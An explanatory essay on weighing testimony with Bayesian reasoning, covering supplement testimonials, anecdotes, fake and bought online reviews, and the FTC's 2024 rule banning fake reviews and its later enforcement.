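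One could reply that Sarah should suspend judgment or average the two estimates. The argument against suspending judgment is that scientists with two good models of the same data don't give up their hypotheses. The argument against averaging is that her evidence doesn't tell her how much weight to give each estimate. But averaging still narrows the range. With equal weights, the colleague's reliability is 55% and Sarah's credence in Mark is 77%, and no weights put her credence below 50% or above 90%.

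The 30% figure also needs more support than jealousy provides. A jealous rival might criticise Mark whether or not his work was good, which would make her a randomiser and leave Sarah's credence at 80%. To justify 90%, Sarah would need to think her colleague is more than twice as likely to complain when Mark's work is good as when it is sloppy. That could be true if good work provokes the jealousy, but the lost award alone doesn't establish it.

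## Advertised testimonials for a product

The seller decides which customers you hear from on a sales page, whereas the acquaintance who posted about vaccines decided for himself what to say. Suppose a web page selling a sleep supplement opens with ten testimonials from people who have finally slept through the night, and gives no other evidence that the supplement works. Even if all ten people are real and sincere, the page should probably make you less confident in the supplement than you were before you saw it.

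### Three kinds of seller

Someone who sells a useless supplement may believe it works or may know that it doesn't. *Con Artists or True Believers?*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, criticizes people who overlook the sincere sellers and call anyone who sells an unsupported product a lying grifter. But some sellers do lie. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged NextMed, which sold weight-loss memberships, with using fake reviews and testimonials, and the company agreed to pay $150,000 to settle.

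There are therefore three hypotheses about the sleep supplement: it works, it is useless but its seller sincerely believes in it, or it is a scam. The priors and rates in this table are illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance that the seller produces such a page | Prior × chance | Credence after seeing the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It works | 30% | 20% | 6% | 14% |
| Sincerely sold but useless | 50% | 40% | 20% | 45% |
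| Scam | 20% | 90% | 18% | 41% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **44%** | **100%** |

The seller of a supplement that works can usually offer better evidence than testimonials, such as a trial. A sincere seller of a useless supplement may have only grateful letters, and a scammer can write the letters himself. Suppose 30% of supplements work, 50% are useless but sold sincerely, and 20% are scams, and that their sellers rely on testimonials 20%, 40% and 90% of the time, respectively. The true-report rate is then 20%, and the false-report rate is the weighted average for the two kinds of useless supplement, (50% × 40% + 20% × 90%) ÷ 70%, or about 54%. The likelihood ratio is 0.37, so seeing an advertisement that relies on testimonials lowers your credence that the supplement works from 30% to 14%.

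A page without testimonials would have raised your credence from 30% to about 43%. The three kinds of seller produce such a page 80%, 60% and 10% of the time, so the probability that the supplement works would be 24% ÷ 56%. The two possible credences, weighted by the probability of each kind of page, average to the original 30%, as conservation of expected evidence requires: 44% × 14% + 56% × 43% ≈ 30%.

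Most of the credence lost by "it works" goes to "scam", which rises from 20% to 41%. "Sincerely sold but useless" drops from 50% to 45%. A hypothesis gains credence only if the page is more probable under that hypothesis than it is overall, which is 44%.

The testimonial page is an anti-reliable source, like the used-car dealer, because such pages are more common for useless supplements, whose sellers have less other evidence to show. Unlike the dealer, the seller may be sincere and not know that the supplement is useless.

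### How many happy customers to expect

Ten satisfied customers are little evidence that the supplement works. Suppose that 10,000 people have bought it, that it does nothing, and that 1% of them are delighted with it anyway. Some would have slept better that month whatever they took, and others feel better because they expect to. The seller then has about 100 happy customers to choose from, and the chance of there being fewer than ten is less than one in 10^30. If the supplement works and delights half of its buyers, there will almost certainly be at least ten too. Ten happy customers are about equally likely in both cases, so their existence should not change your credence that the supplement works.

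How much advertised testimonials should raise your credence depends on how many people bought the product. The table again assumes that 1% of buyers are delighted with a useless supplement and 50% with a working one.

| Buyers | Chance of at least ten happy customers if it is useless | Chance if it works | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 600 trillion | 59% | 350 trillion |
| 200 | 1 in 25,000 | almost 100% | 25,000 |
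| 500 | 3% | almost 100% | 32 |
| 1,000 | 54% | almost 100% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1 |

Ten happy customers out of a known twenty would be overwhelming evidence that the supplement does something, with a likelihood ratio of 350 trillion. Your credence would still stop well short of certainty, because a ratio that large would mostly make you wonder whether the seller had really listed all the buyers. Jaynes was not convinced by Mrs Stewart's card guesses for a similar reason.

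The likelihood ratio also depends on the 1% chance that a useless pill pleases at least ten out of twenty customers. If 30% of bad sleepers would be pleased with any pill, that chance is about 5%, and the ratio is only 12. For a cold remedy, ten happy customers out of twenty might be no evidence that it works, because people get over colds anyway.

A seller can also choose the most dramatic stories. Suppose that people who take a useless diet pill have an average weight change of zero over three months, with a standard deviation of 10 pounds. You would expect the greatest loss to be about 19 pounds among 20 buyers and about 38 pounds among 10,000, although the pill is no better.

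But selection can't explain every testimonial. Cleland, Gross and colleagues (2002) examined 300 adverts, most from the first half of 2001, for the FTC staff report *Weight-Loss Advertising*. In one, which ran in nine magazines, a woman said she had gone from 268 pounds to 148 in seven weeks without changing what she ate. She would have needed to burn 8,571 more calories a day than she took in, which is impossible even on a complete fast. However many customers the company had, none could have had this experience, so the testimonial is strong evidence that the seller is dishonest or doesn't check its claims.

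Cleland and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a testimonial can deceive. The customer may not have had the reported result, may have had it because of something else, such as exercise, or may have had a result that most customers did not. Only the first requires a false statement. In the other two cases, a truthful customer can still give the reader a false belief about the product.

Customers can also be sincerely wrong about their own results. *Alternative cancer clinics' use of Google listings and reviews* identified 23 negative reviews that accused clinics of misrepresenting how well treatment had worked. One family wrote that a clinic in Arizona had reported a 37% reduction in the cancer, but an oncologist at home then found it was spreading. These accusations from unhappy customers need the same scrutiny as praise. But if the family's account is accurate, a patient who recorded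 a testimonial before going home would have sincerely believed it.

Readers seem to pay little attention to how many customers did not get the advertised results. Hastak and Mazis (2004), in *Effects of Consumer Testimonials*, interviewed 1,624 people in shopping malls in 12 American cities after showing them adverts for fictitious products. One advert quoted five people who had lost between 24 and 36 pounds on a diet programme. The table shows how readers' understanding of it varied with the disclaimer, which was in bold red type.

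| Disclaimer in the advert | Readers who thought it suggested that new users would lose at least 24 pounds | Readers who thought it suggested that at least half of new users would |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 40% |
| "Results not typical" | 75% | 44% |
| "The average WeightGuard user loses about 10 pounds in three months" | 38% | 26% |

Each version had only about 65 readers, so the apparent increase with "Results not typical" may be due to chance. The disclaimer didn't help much, and it gives readers little basis for estimating their likely weight loss, since it is true whether the typical customer loses 20 pounds or none. The average of 10 pounds is far more informative because it includes customers who do not appear in the advert. Even so, when Hastak and Mazis asked for readers' own opinions, 46% of those who had seen the average expected new users to lose at least 20 pounds.

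### What the seller's choice tells you

The sales page gives a reader three separate pieces of evidence: that happy customers exist, that the seller chose to lead with them, and how closely the page resembles known scams. The existence of happy customers has a likelihood ratio of about 1, since almost any seller with enough buyers can find ten of them and a scammer can invent them. The fall from 30% to 14% comes from the seller's choice, because the rates of 20%, 40% and 90% describe how often each kind of seller would choose to sell this way.

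Advertising with testimonials instead of a study counts against a supplement only if sellers of working supplements do it less often than other sellers. There is some reason to think they do. Cleland and colleagues explain that American law requires companies to have reliable scientific evidence before they make health claims in adverts, and that anecdotes do not qualify. A seller who obeys the law should therefore have a study to show you.

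The next table changes the rates but keeps the priors at 30%, 50% and 20%.

| Assumption | Rate if it works | Rate if sincere but useless | Rate if a scam | Credence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | 40% | 90% | 14% |
| Scammers use testimonials no more than sincere sellers of useless products | 20% | 40% | 40% | 18% |
| Sellers of working products use them as often as those sincere sellers | 40% | 40% | 90% | 24% |
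| Break-even point | 54% | 40% | 90% | 30% |
| Sellers of working products nearly always use them | 80% | 40% | 90% | 39% |

Products that don't work advertise testimonials 54% of the time on average. Testimonials should raise your credence that a product works if a working one would be more likely than that to advertise them, and lower it if less likely. A good piano teacher may well be above 54%, because nobody runs trials of individual piano teachers, so praise from pupils is the natural thing for her to put on her website.

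If the rate for working products lies between the rates for the two kinds of useless product, whether the page raises or lowers your credence depends on how common you think scams are. If the rate for working products is 50%, the page lowers your credence to 28% with the original priors. If you instead think only 5% of such products are scams and 65% are sincerely sold but useless, the same page raises it to 33%. The same testimonials can therefore move two people's credences in opposite directions, as the telepathy report did with Anna and Ben.

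A seller's reassurance can count against it. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices and let them display its seal. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with safety ratings from a service called SiteAdvisor, using a sample of more than 500,000 popular websites. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. His explanation in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* is that TRUSTe did not check sites thoroughly and that less trustworthy sites were keener to get a seal.

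TRUSTe (2006) disagreed, saying that 12% of applicants failed to get a certificate and that every site that got one had to change something first. Both statements could be true and the certified sites could still be worse than average, if the applicants were bad enough to begin with. A better defence would be that TRUSTe assessed how sites handled personal information, so a site could meet its standards and still be untrustworthy in some other way. Edelman also disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Whoever was right, about 95% of the sites with a seal were trustworthy by SiteAdvisor's ratings, so the seal was evidence against a site but not nearly enough to make the site probably bad.

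### How often real sellers use testimonials

Nobody seems to have measured the rates used in the example. Researchers would have to sort sellers into honest and fraudulent by an independent test, then count the testimonials in each group. The nearest evidence comes from studies of one type of business at a time.

Zenone, Snyder and colleagues (2023), in *Advertising Alternative Cancer Treatments and Approaches on Meta Social Media Platforms*, collected 310 adverts that 11 alternative cancer clinics were running in December 2021. Testimonials appeared in 54% of them. Vater, Donohue and colleagues (2014), in *What are cancer centers advertising to the public?*, studied adverts for conventional American cancer centres in magazines and on television in 2012. According to The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer specialists, 44% of those adverts included endorsements from patients, and none described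 the result a typical patient could expect.

Cook, Richey and colleagues (2021), in *Weighing up the evidence used by direct-to-consumer stem cell businesses*, found patient testimonials on the websites of 42 of 59 American businesses that sold unapproved stem-cell treatments (71%). *Direct-to-consumer advertising of success rates for medically assisted reproduction* found them on the websites of 49 of 79 British fertility clinics (62%).

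If we assume that the conventional providers sell something that works and the others sell something that does not, the likelihood ratios are 0.81 for the cancer adverts and 0.87 for the websites. These would lower a prior of 30% to 26% and 27% respectively, a much smaller drop than in the example.

These comparisons are very rough. A single clinic placed 47% of the alternative cancer adverts. The cancer studies cover different media nine years apart, and the website studies cover different countries and treatments. The gap between 71% and 62% could easily be due to chance with so few sites. An unproven treatment may also still be useful.

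Respectable sellers often use testimonials, and not always fairly. For its *U.S. Cancer Centers Deceptive Testimonials Database*, the watchdog TINA.org reviewed the cancer centres that spent the most on advertising in 2017. It concluded that 43 of the 48 still in business promoted unusual patient results without clearly disclosing what patients should generally expect.

The sleep page, however, has testimonials but no results, which is less common than having testimonials at all. In the fertility study, 67% of the clinics reported their outcomes, while only 24% of the stem-cell businesses gave any clinical data of their own, even just a count of patients treated. Neither study reports how many sites had testimonials but no results. If sites with testimonials were as likely to publish results as sites without them, the share would be about 20% for the fertility clinics and 54% for the stem-cell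 businesses. These figures happen to match the true-report and false-report rates in the example, but the match is only weak evidence that those rates are reasonable, because the independence assumption is a guess and the two studies counted different things as results.

### Resemblance to known scams

A supplement page's resemblance to a scam is evidence about the kind of seller, and so about how likely the supplement is to work, though it does not make the supplement useless. Suppose the sleep page also has a countdown clock and promises results by the weekend. Among sellers who lead with testimonials, suppose 5% of those with working supplements do both, as do 10% of sincere sellers of useless ones and 60% of scammers. Multiplying these rates by the earlier credences of 14%, 45% and 41% and rescaling gives 2% for "it works", 15% for "sincerely sold but useless" and 82% for "scam".

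A feature helps identify scams if it is much more common among scams than among other pages, and the most familiar features of scams may not meet this condition. The FTC calls endorsements from supposedly satisfied customers a staple of weight-loss adverts, but Cleland and colleagues found they were common in adverts for nearly every type of weight-loss product. The table gives the percentage of adverts for four types of product that used each technique.

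| Technique | Dietary supplements (157 adverts) | Patches and creams (11) | Meal replacements (33) | Diet programmes and centres (21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testimonials | 59% | 45% | 70% | 76% |
| Before-and-after photographs | 33% | 36% | 36% | 76% |
| "Clinically proven" | 53% | 82% | 36% | 10% |
| No diet or exercise needed | 55% | 27% | 12% | 14% |

Meal replacements and diet programmes can at least help people eat less, whereas the supplements were often of unproven value. Yet adverts for the more plausible products used testimonials more often. If all you know about one of these adverts is that it contains a testimonial, you should be slightly more inclined to think it is for a diet programme than for a supplement. Supplement adverts were about four times as likely as diet programme adverts to claim that you need no diet or exercise, and about five times as likely to use the words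 "clinically proven".

Product type is an imperfect guide to honesty. The FTC also took action against large diet centres in the 1990s, partly over unrepresentative testimonials. Adverts for hypnosis also often promised permanent weight loss without diet or exercise, and 96% of them used testimonials. The 300 adverts were not a random sample either.

Rates like these also go out of date. In 2003 the FTC asked the media not to run adverts with obviously false weight-loss claims. It then found that the proportion of adverts for supplements, creams and patches that made such claims had dropped from almost 50% in 2001 to 15% in 2004. Where an advert runs matters too. When Cleland and colleagues wrote their report, the ABC, CBS and NBC television networks required advertisers to submit proof of their claims, so a testimonial there had passed a check that it would not have faced in a tabloid. Most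 other media did little or no screening.

*Connection Theory Has Less Than No Evidence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates two weaknesses of lists of warning signs. It attacks a theory of psychology promoted by the organisation Leverage Research. The post lists more than a dozen warning signs, including that amateurs invented the theory, that they never published it for review, that nobody outside their community knew of it, and that its early studies had a 100% success rate.

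One reader replied that several of the criticisms also applied to many of the forum's own unusual ideas, such as its views on the danger from unfriendly AI. This objection matters because a warning sign is weak evidence if sound but unconventional ideas have it nearly as often as bad ones do. The signs are also correlated, a problem Satvik Beri warned about. For example, a theory that nobody has published will usually be unknown to outsiders, and scammers may copy the countdown clock and the promise of quick results from the same template.

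### Praise from a friend

Now suppose that you learn about the supplement from a friend who uses it and is not paid to recommend it. Say that the chance of hearing her praise is 30% if the supplement works, 10% if it is sincerely sold but useless, and 5% if it is a scam. The calculation is then:

P(works | praise) = (0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.09 ÷ 0.15 = 60%

Your friend's praise for the supplement has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. She might use the same words as a customer on the sales page, but nobody searched through 10,000 buyers to find her. Whether you hear praise from her depends mostly on whether she bought the supplement and liked it, and she is more likely to like it if it works.

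If you read the sales page first and then hear from your friend, your credence falls from 30% to 14% and then rises to 38%, provided the page did not influence her. Her praise counts for less if she earns a commission. Suppose she would then praise the supplement 30% of the time if it worked, 30% of the time if it was sincerely sold but useless, and 60% of the time if it was a scam, because scams depend more heavily on recruiting people's friends. Her praise alone would then lower your credence from 30% to 25%.

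Friends can still be mistaken, and the 10% rate for a useless supplement accounts for those who would have slept better anyway. Among your many friends, the ones who tried the supplement and noticed nothing are also unlikely to mention it. Asking a friend who you know has taken it removes this selection, because you would hear a lukewarm answer as readily as an enthusiastic one.

Scam sites get much worse reviews when they can't choose which customers speak. *LOKI* (2025), a paper about a system that finds scam websites through search queries, looked up the sites it found on the review platform Trustpilot. Of the 5,540 that had ratings, 61% were rated "Poor" and 12% "Excellent", and some of the good ratings may have been fake. But a shopper who checked would usually have found no rating, because only about one scam site in ten had one.

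### Does every anecdote count a little?

A happy customer chosen at random is evidence for a product, because working products please more people than useless ones do. If a working supplement delights half of its buyers and a useless one delights 1%, a randomly chosen buyer who is delighted provides a likelihood ratio of 50 in favour of the supplement working. When the seller chooses the customer, you would see a delighted one on the page whether or not the supplement worked, so the testimonial need not favour the product and can even be evidence against it.

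A common reply is that anecdotes count only when there are more of them than you would expect if the claim were false. This is closer to the truth, but a number above that level can still be evidence against the claim. Suppose that you read every post on a forum about sleep. You would expect 10 enthusiastic posts a year about a useless supplement and 50 about one that works. If people post independently of each other, the likelihood ratio for seeing exactly k posts is

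(50 ÷ 10)^k × e^−(50 − 10)

Twenty posts is twice as many as you would expect for a useless supplement, but the likelihood ratio is about 1/2,500 because a supplement that worked should have produced far more. The ratio first exceeds 1 at 25 posts. If a working supplement would produce only 12 posts a year instead of 50, the threshold is 11, and the common reply is nearly correct.

You can update on anecdotes without knowing how many to expect if the claim is false, though some people argue otherwise. With any kind of evidence, you never know exactly how much to expect if the claim is true or if it is false, so you have to average over your guesses. If you have no idea whether a useless supplement would attract five enthusiastic posts or 500, then 20 posts should hardly change your mind.

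Commenters on *Connection Theory Has Less Than No Evidence* had a similar argument. The theory's supporters had only some poorly conducted, unpublished case studies. One reader said that these were still evidence for the theory, though very poor evidence. Another replied that a case that supports a rival theory better is evidence against Connection Theory. A third used a coin to show that this is not always true. The coin may be fair, or it may land heads 80% or 95% of the time, and one toss lands heads. The table shows how this result changes the probability of the 80% hypothesis.

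| Prior that it is fair | Prior for 80% heads | Prior for 95% heads | Credence in 80% heads after one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 46% |
| 70% | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| 70% | 25% | 5% | 33% |

The head is always more likely under the 95% hypothesis than under the 80% hypothesis, yet the 80% hypothesis loses credence only in the first row. In the other rows, the most likely alternative is a fair coin, which makes the head less likely. Evidence supports a hypothesis if it is more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternatives on average, weighted by their probabilities. The second commenter's rule holds only if the better-fitting rival is the only alternative.

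The reader who had proposed that rule replied that nobody could do this calculation for all possible theories of the mind, because nobody can say how probable poor case studies would be if Connection Theory were false. An exact figure is impossible, but a rough one is enough here. Enthusiasts for a mistaken theory of psychology can nearly always find a few cases that seem to fit it, so the likelihood ratio for a handful of such cases is close to 1. The case studies are therefore almost no evidence either way. They support the theory less than its supporters wanted, and they count against it less than the post's title claims.

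The hardest anecdote to discount is your own experience. *The Personal Anecdote as Sales Pitch* (2012), a post on a sceptical blog about medicine, describes how, whenever its author criticises a dubious treatment, commenters reply that they don't care what the science says because they tried the product and their symptoms improved. The seller didn't select your experience, and you know you aren't lying about it, but you still need to know how often the symptoms would have improved without the product. If 70% of bad sleepers improve within a month on their own and 80% improve with a working supplement, your improvement has a likelihood ratio of 8/7 and raises a 30% credence that the supplement works to 33%. To learn more from your own case, you would have to start and stop the supplement several times, preferably without knowing which weeks you were taking it.

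## Five-star reviews that may be fake

Testimonials on a sales page are weak evidence because the seller picks them. Star ratings on a retailer's website can avoid this problem because the seller can't choose which customers post reviews, but a seller can still pay for reviews. A five-star rating may therefore reflect a good product, a dishonest seller, or both, and you have to judge how much each contributed. If enough sellers are dishonest, a five-star rating can be a worse sign of quality than a four-star rating.

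### From stars to expected quality

In *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages*, Bhui and Gershman modelled a shopper who knows that some reviews are fake. Quality runs from 1 to 5, and the shopper initially thinks the five levels are equally likely, so the expected quality is 3. Each product's reviews are either all real or all fake. Real reviews show the true quality. Fake ones show five stars with probability 0.8 and four stars with probability 0.2, regardless of the product's quality.

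Suppose that 100 of 1,000 products have fake reviews, and that 80 of these show five stars and 20 show four. The 900 products with real reviews are divided equally among the five ratings, 180 to each. Then 80 of the 260 five-star products (31%) have fake reviews, compared with 20 of the 200 four-star products (10%) and none of the 180 three-star products.

If the reviews are real, the quality equals the number of stars. If they are fake, the stars carry no information and the expected quality is still 3. For a rating of r stars, this gives

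expected quality = r × P(real | r) + 3 × P(fake | r)

Let f be the share of products with fake reviews, and s the probability that fake reviews show r stars. Bhui and Gershman's formula is then

expected quality = [r(1 − f) + 15sf] ÷ [(1 − f) + 5sf]

where 5 is the number of quality levels and 15 is their sum.

| Share of products with fake reviews | Chance that five stars are fake | Chance that four stars are fake | Expected quality, five stars | Expected quality, four stars |
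|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 10% | 4.38 | 3.90 |
| 25% | 57% | 25% | 3.86 | 3.75 |
| 33.3% | 67% | 33% | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 3.40 | 3.50 |

Real and fake reviews both give four stars 20% of the time, so a four-star rating is no evidence of faking. Fake reviews are four times as likely as real ones to give five stars, so as faking spreads, a five-star rating loses value as a sign of quality much faster than a four-star rating does. The two ratings are equally good signs when a third of products have fake reviews, and five stars is the worse sign when more than a third do.

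When half of products have fake reviews, five-star products are worse than four-star products only on average. A five-star product has a 36% chance of being top quality, compared with 10% for a four-star product. But it also has a 32% chance of being at one of the two lowest quality levels, compared with 20%. A shopper who wants the best earbuds and can easily return bad ones should still try the five-star pair.

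The reversal also depends on fakers preferring five stars. If they posted fours and fives equally often, five stars would always be a better sign than four. If they posted only fives, the reversal would happen once just one product in six had fake reviews.

### Explaining away

When evidence has two possible causes, learning that one was at work reduces the support for the other. This is called explaining away, a term Bhui and Gershman credit to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For example, when you found out that the neighbour who warned you about jellyfish was selling tickets for the indoor pool, the warning became weaker evidence of jellyfish.

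In the model, quality and faking are independent until you see the rating. Suppose that 10% of products have fake reviews and a pair of earbuds has five stars. If a friend tests the earbuds and finds that they are top quality, the chance that the reviews are fake drops from 31% to 8%. If she finds that they are mediocre, the reviews must be fake.

Suppose instead you learn that the retailer makes the earbuds, and this raises your estimate, before considering the stars, of the chance of faking from 10% to 50%. The expected quality falls from 4.38 to 3.40. If the earbuds had no rating, the same discovery would have left the expected quality at 3, because good and bad manufacturers are equally likely to fake reviews in this model.

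### How shoppers responded

Bhui and Gershman tested this situation on 906 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and analysed the answers of 852 after excluding those who gave numbers outside the permitted range. Participants imagined shopping for earbuds on a large website where earbuds averaged three stars, and finding a pair with 20 reviews. They rated how three, four or five stars would change their wish to buy, from −100 to 100, and how likely the reviews were to be fake or biased, from 0 to 100. They then learned that the retailer was also the manufacturer, and answered the same questions again.

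| Average effect of one extra star | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| On the wish to buy | +28.9 points | +20.4 points |
| On the suspicion that reviews are fake or biased | +9.8 points | +13.5 points |

The first figure, 28.9, is the coefficient for stars in the regression. The interaction coefficient, which measures how much the news changed the effect of a star, is −8.5, with a 95% probability of lying between −9.9 and −7.1. On average, more stars made people keener to buy even when they knew the retailer had a reason to cheat.

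For 142 people (16.7%), more stars lowered the wish to buy at some point after the news. Of these, 61 liked four stars best, as the model predicts when faking is common. Another 54 became less keen with every extra star. The basic model can't produce this pattern, because expected quality with five stars never falls below 3. Bhui and Gershman accounted for it by assuming that people also dislike dealing with a cheat:

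value = expected quality − λ × P(fake | r)

Here λ is the strength of the dislike. With λ at 4 and fake reviews on a quarter of products, three stars are worth 3, four stars 2.75 and five stars 1.57. Even this extended model doesn't naturally explain why the remaining 27 people liked four stars least.

The experiment supports the direction of the effect better than the exact numbers. Bhui and Gershman gave participants no probabilities, and participants put the chance that even three-star reviews were fake or biased at about 26%. Everyone also heard the news second, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. People whose keenness fell more tended to become more suspicious, but the correlation was modest, at about 0.24.

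### When a bad sign has an excuse

Explaining away can also make a bad sign look better. In 1962 the car rental company Avis, which was less popular than Hertz, began advertising with the slogan "We're No. 2—that means we try harder". Second place normally suggests worse service, but if the leader can buy popularity through advertising, its position is weaker evidence of quality, and the smaller company must have earned its customers another way.

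Bhui and Gershman tested a version of the slogan on people choosing between two fictitious rental companies, and analysed the answers of 1,711. When participants read that richer companies could advertise more, 65% said the slogan made them more likely to choose the second-place company. When they read that both companies advertised about the same amount, 55% did. The slogan still worked on most people in that group, so explaining away accounts for only part of its appeal. Some participants said they liked the company's honesty.

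### Who buys reviews

In the model, good and bad products are equally likely to have fake reviews. Suppose instead that the share of products with fake reviews is 25% overall but varies with quality. The shares in this table are illustrative and change by 10 percentage points from one quality level to the next.

| Which products have fake reviews | Expected quality, five stars | Expected quality, four stars |
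|---|---|---|
| All levels equally (25%) | 3.86 | 3.75 |
| Mostly bad ones (45% of the worst, 5% of the best) | 3.56 | 3.59 |
| Mostly good ones (5% of the worst, 45% of the best) | 4.23 | 3.94 |

If sellers buy fake reviews mainly for bad products, a five-star rating is already a slightly worse sign than a four-star one when a quarter of products have fake reviews. If they buy them mainly for good products, a five-star rating is more encouraging than in the original model, even though more than half of five-star ratings are fake.

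Sellers of good products could be the main buyers of fake reviews, because a new product without reviews has trouble attracting its first customers, however good it is. In Dellarocas's (2006) economic model, high-quality sellers buy the most fake reviews if demand rises faster and faster as ratings improve. Fake reviews would then work like advertising, which is most profitable for products that customers buy again.

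The cost of a review points the other way. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, found that Amazon sellers recruit customers through private Facebook groups. The customer buys the product, posts a five-star review and then gets a refund through PayPal. For about 15% of products the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24. The seller therefore loses the cost of making the product, the sales tax, and the PayPal and Amazon fees. If m is the share of the price left after production costs, and Amazon takes 8%, the number of extra sales that pay for one review is

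(1.175 − m) ÷ (m − 0.08)

Suppose two products both sell for $25, but the worse one costs $15 to make and the better one costs $20. The seller of the worse product needs 2.4 extra sales to pay for a review, while the seller of the better one needs 8.1. Buying reviews is therefore a better bargain for sellers who charge the same price for a worse product.

### What happened to products with bought reviews

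To see who buys reviews, He and colleagues sent research assistants into the Facebook groups from October 2019 to June 2020. The assistants picked posts as randomly as they could, searched Amazon for the products, and identified about 1,500. The researchers compared these products with others on the same pages of search results.

| | Products whose sellers bought reviews | Competing products |
|---|---|---|
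| Average rating | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Median number of reviews | 45 | 59 |
| Median age | 156 days | 466 days |
| Median price | $24 | $21 |

Sellers bought reviews for many products that already had plenty of reviews and high ratings. Of all the products they bought reviews for, a quarter already had at least 167 reviews, and only about 8% had none. The ratings may have been high partly because the sellers had bought reviews before the researchers noticed them.

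A good rating is very weak evidence that a seller buys reviews. Among products whose sellers bought reviews, 86% had at least four stars, compared with 80.5% of competing products, a likelihood ratio of only 1.07. Five stars were much stronger evidence of faking in Bhui and Gershman's model because they assumed that a product's reviews are either all real or all fake. On Amazon, bought reviews mix with real ones and move the average only a little.

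In *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio tracked the products' new reviews week by week. The average rating rose from 4.3 to a peak of 4.5 after recruiting began, and started to fall about two weeks later. The number of weekly reviews nearly doubled. They estimate that weekly sales rose from around 16 units to roughly 20.

Many sellers cut prices and advertised more at the same time, so higher sales did not prove that the reviews had worked. The researchers therefore used a period in March 2020 when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who had recruited reviewers just before or during the purge got little benefit from the reviews. Compared with them, other sellers who recruited reviewers improved their sales rank by about 16%.

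Within eight weeks after the sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, the average rating of new reviews fell from 4.4 to 4.1. The share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products, and sales fell. Sherry He and colleagues concluded that sellers use fake reviews mainly for low-quality products.

Some of this fall would have happened even if real customers were as satisfied as before, because the average drops and the share of one-star reviews rises when paid five-star reviews stop arriving. But the average ended up lower than the 4.3 it had been before recruiting began, which the loss of paid reviews alone does not explain. The one-star reviews also put more emphasis on product quality, so some buyers were probably disappointed. Even so, many of these products may have been ordinary rather than terrible, since 4.1 is close to the 4.2 that competing products displayed, though the two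 figures are not strictly comparable.

Bought reviews therefore give shoppers reason to discount a rating modestly. If real customers give a product 4.1 stars on average, paid five-star reviews would have to make up a third of the total to raise the average to 4.4. Amazon eventually deleted about half of the reviews on the products that He and colleagues tracked, but the deletions took more than 100 days on average. A rating that has held up for several months after the last burst of reviews is therefore better evidence than a rating during a burst.

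### How a penalty changes the evidence

In August 2024 the FTC adopted a rule that allows it to seek civil penalties from businesses that knowingly deal in fake reviews. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Announces Final Rule Banning Fake Reviews* (2024) sets out what businesses may not do:

- create, sell or buy reviews or testimonials by people who do not exist or have not used the product, or that misrepresent someone's experience
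- pay for reviews on condition that they are positive, or that they are negative
- publish reviews by company insiders without disclosing the connection
- present a review website they control as independent
- use groundless threats to suppress bad reviews, or hide them and imply that the remaining ones are complete
- buy or sell fake followers and views

The Facebook refunds break the second of these prohibitions, because the customer gets the money only for a five-star review. The rule took effect on 21 October 2024. The FTC explained that suing companies one at a time, without the threat of civil penalties, might not be enough to deter them. The Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* had also made it harder for the agency to recover money for consumers.

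How much a penalty deters a seller from buying reviews depends on how likely it is. The seller of the $25 product that costs $15 to make pays about $19 for each bought review and earns $8 from each extra sale. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation. If each bought review has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to that penalty, its expected cost rises by $53, and the seller needs nine extra sales to cover it instead of 2.4. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected cost rises by only 53 cents.

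Now consider the claim that a product is of top quality in Bhui and Gershman's model. Suppose a credible penalty reduces the share of products with fake reviews from 25% to 5%.

| Share with fake reviews | True-report rate (five stars if top quality) | False-report rate (five stars if not) | Likelihood ratio | Credence in top quality after seeing five stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 54% |
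| 5% | 99% | 4% | 24.75 | 86% |

The penalty makes the same five stars much stronger evidence, mostly by cutting the false-report rate. It can do this because it makes only false praise more expensive. The rule's exemptions help by letting a business ask all its customers for reviews, and by not holding it liable for buying or spreading fake ones merely because it hosts them. If the rule had discouraged honest sellers from asking for reviews, fewer good products would have had any, and the true-report rate would have dropped too.

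The effect depends on how likely sellers think they are to be caught. Enforcement has increased since the end of 2025:

- In December 2025 the FTC sent ten companies warning letters about possible violations.
- In April 2026 it brought and settled a case against TruHeight, which sells supplements that it said made children taller. The FTC alleged that employees and vendors had written some of the reviews, and that customers had received free products or discounts for five-star ones. According to Truth in Advertising's *Ad or Not*, the complaint said that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website.
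- In May 2026 the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a supposed home repair business. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the complaint seeks civil penalties for fake reviews, and alleges that the company employed no technicians at all.
- In November 2026 the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle allegations that included misleading customers about reviews and suppressing negative ones. As D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, reports, the company did not admit liability.

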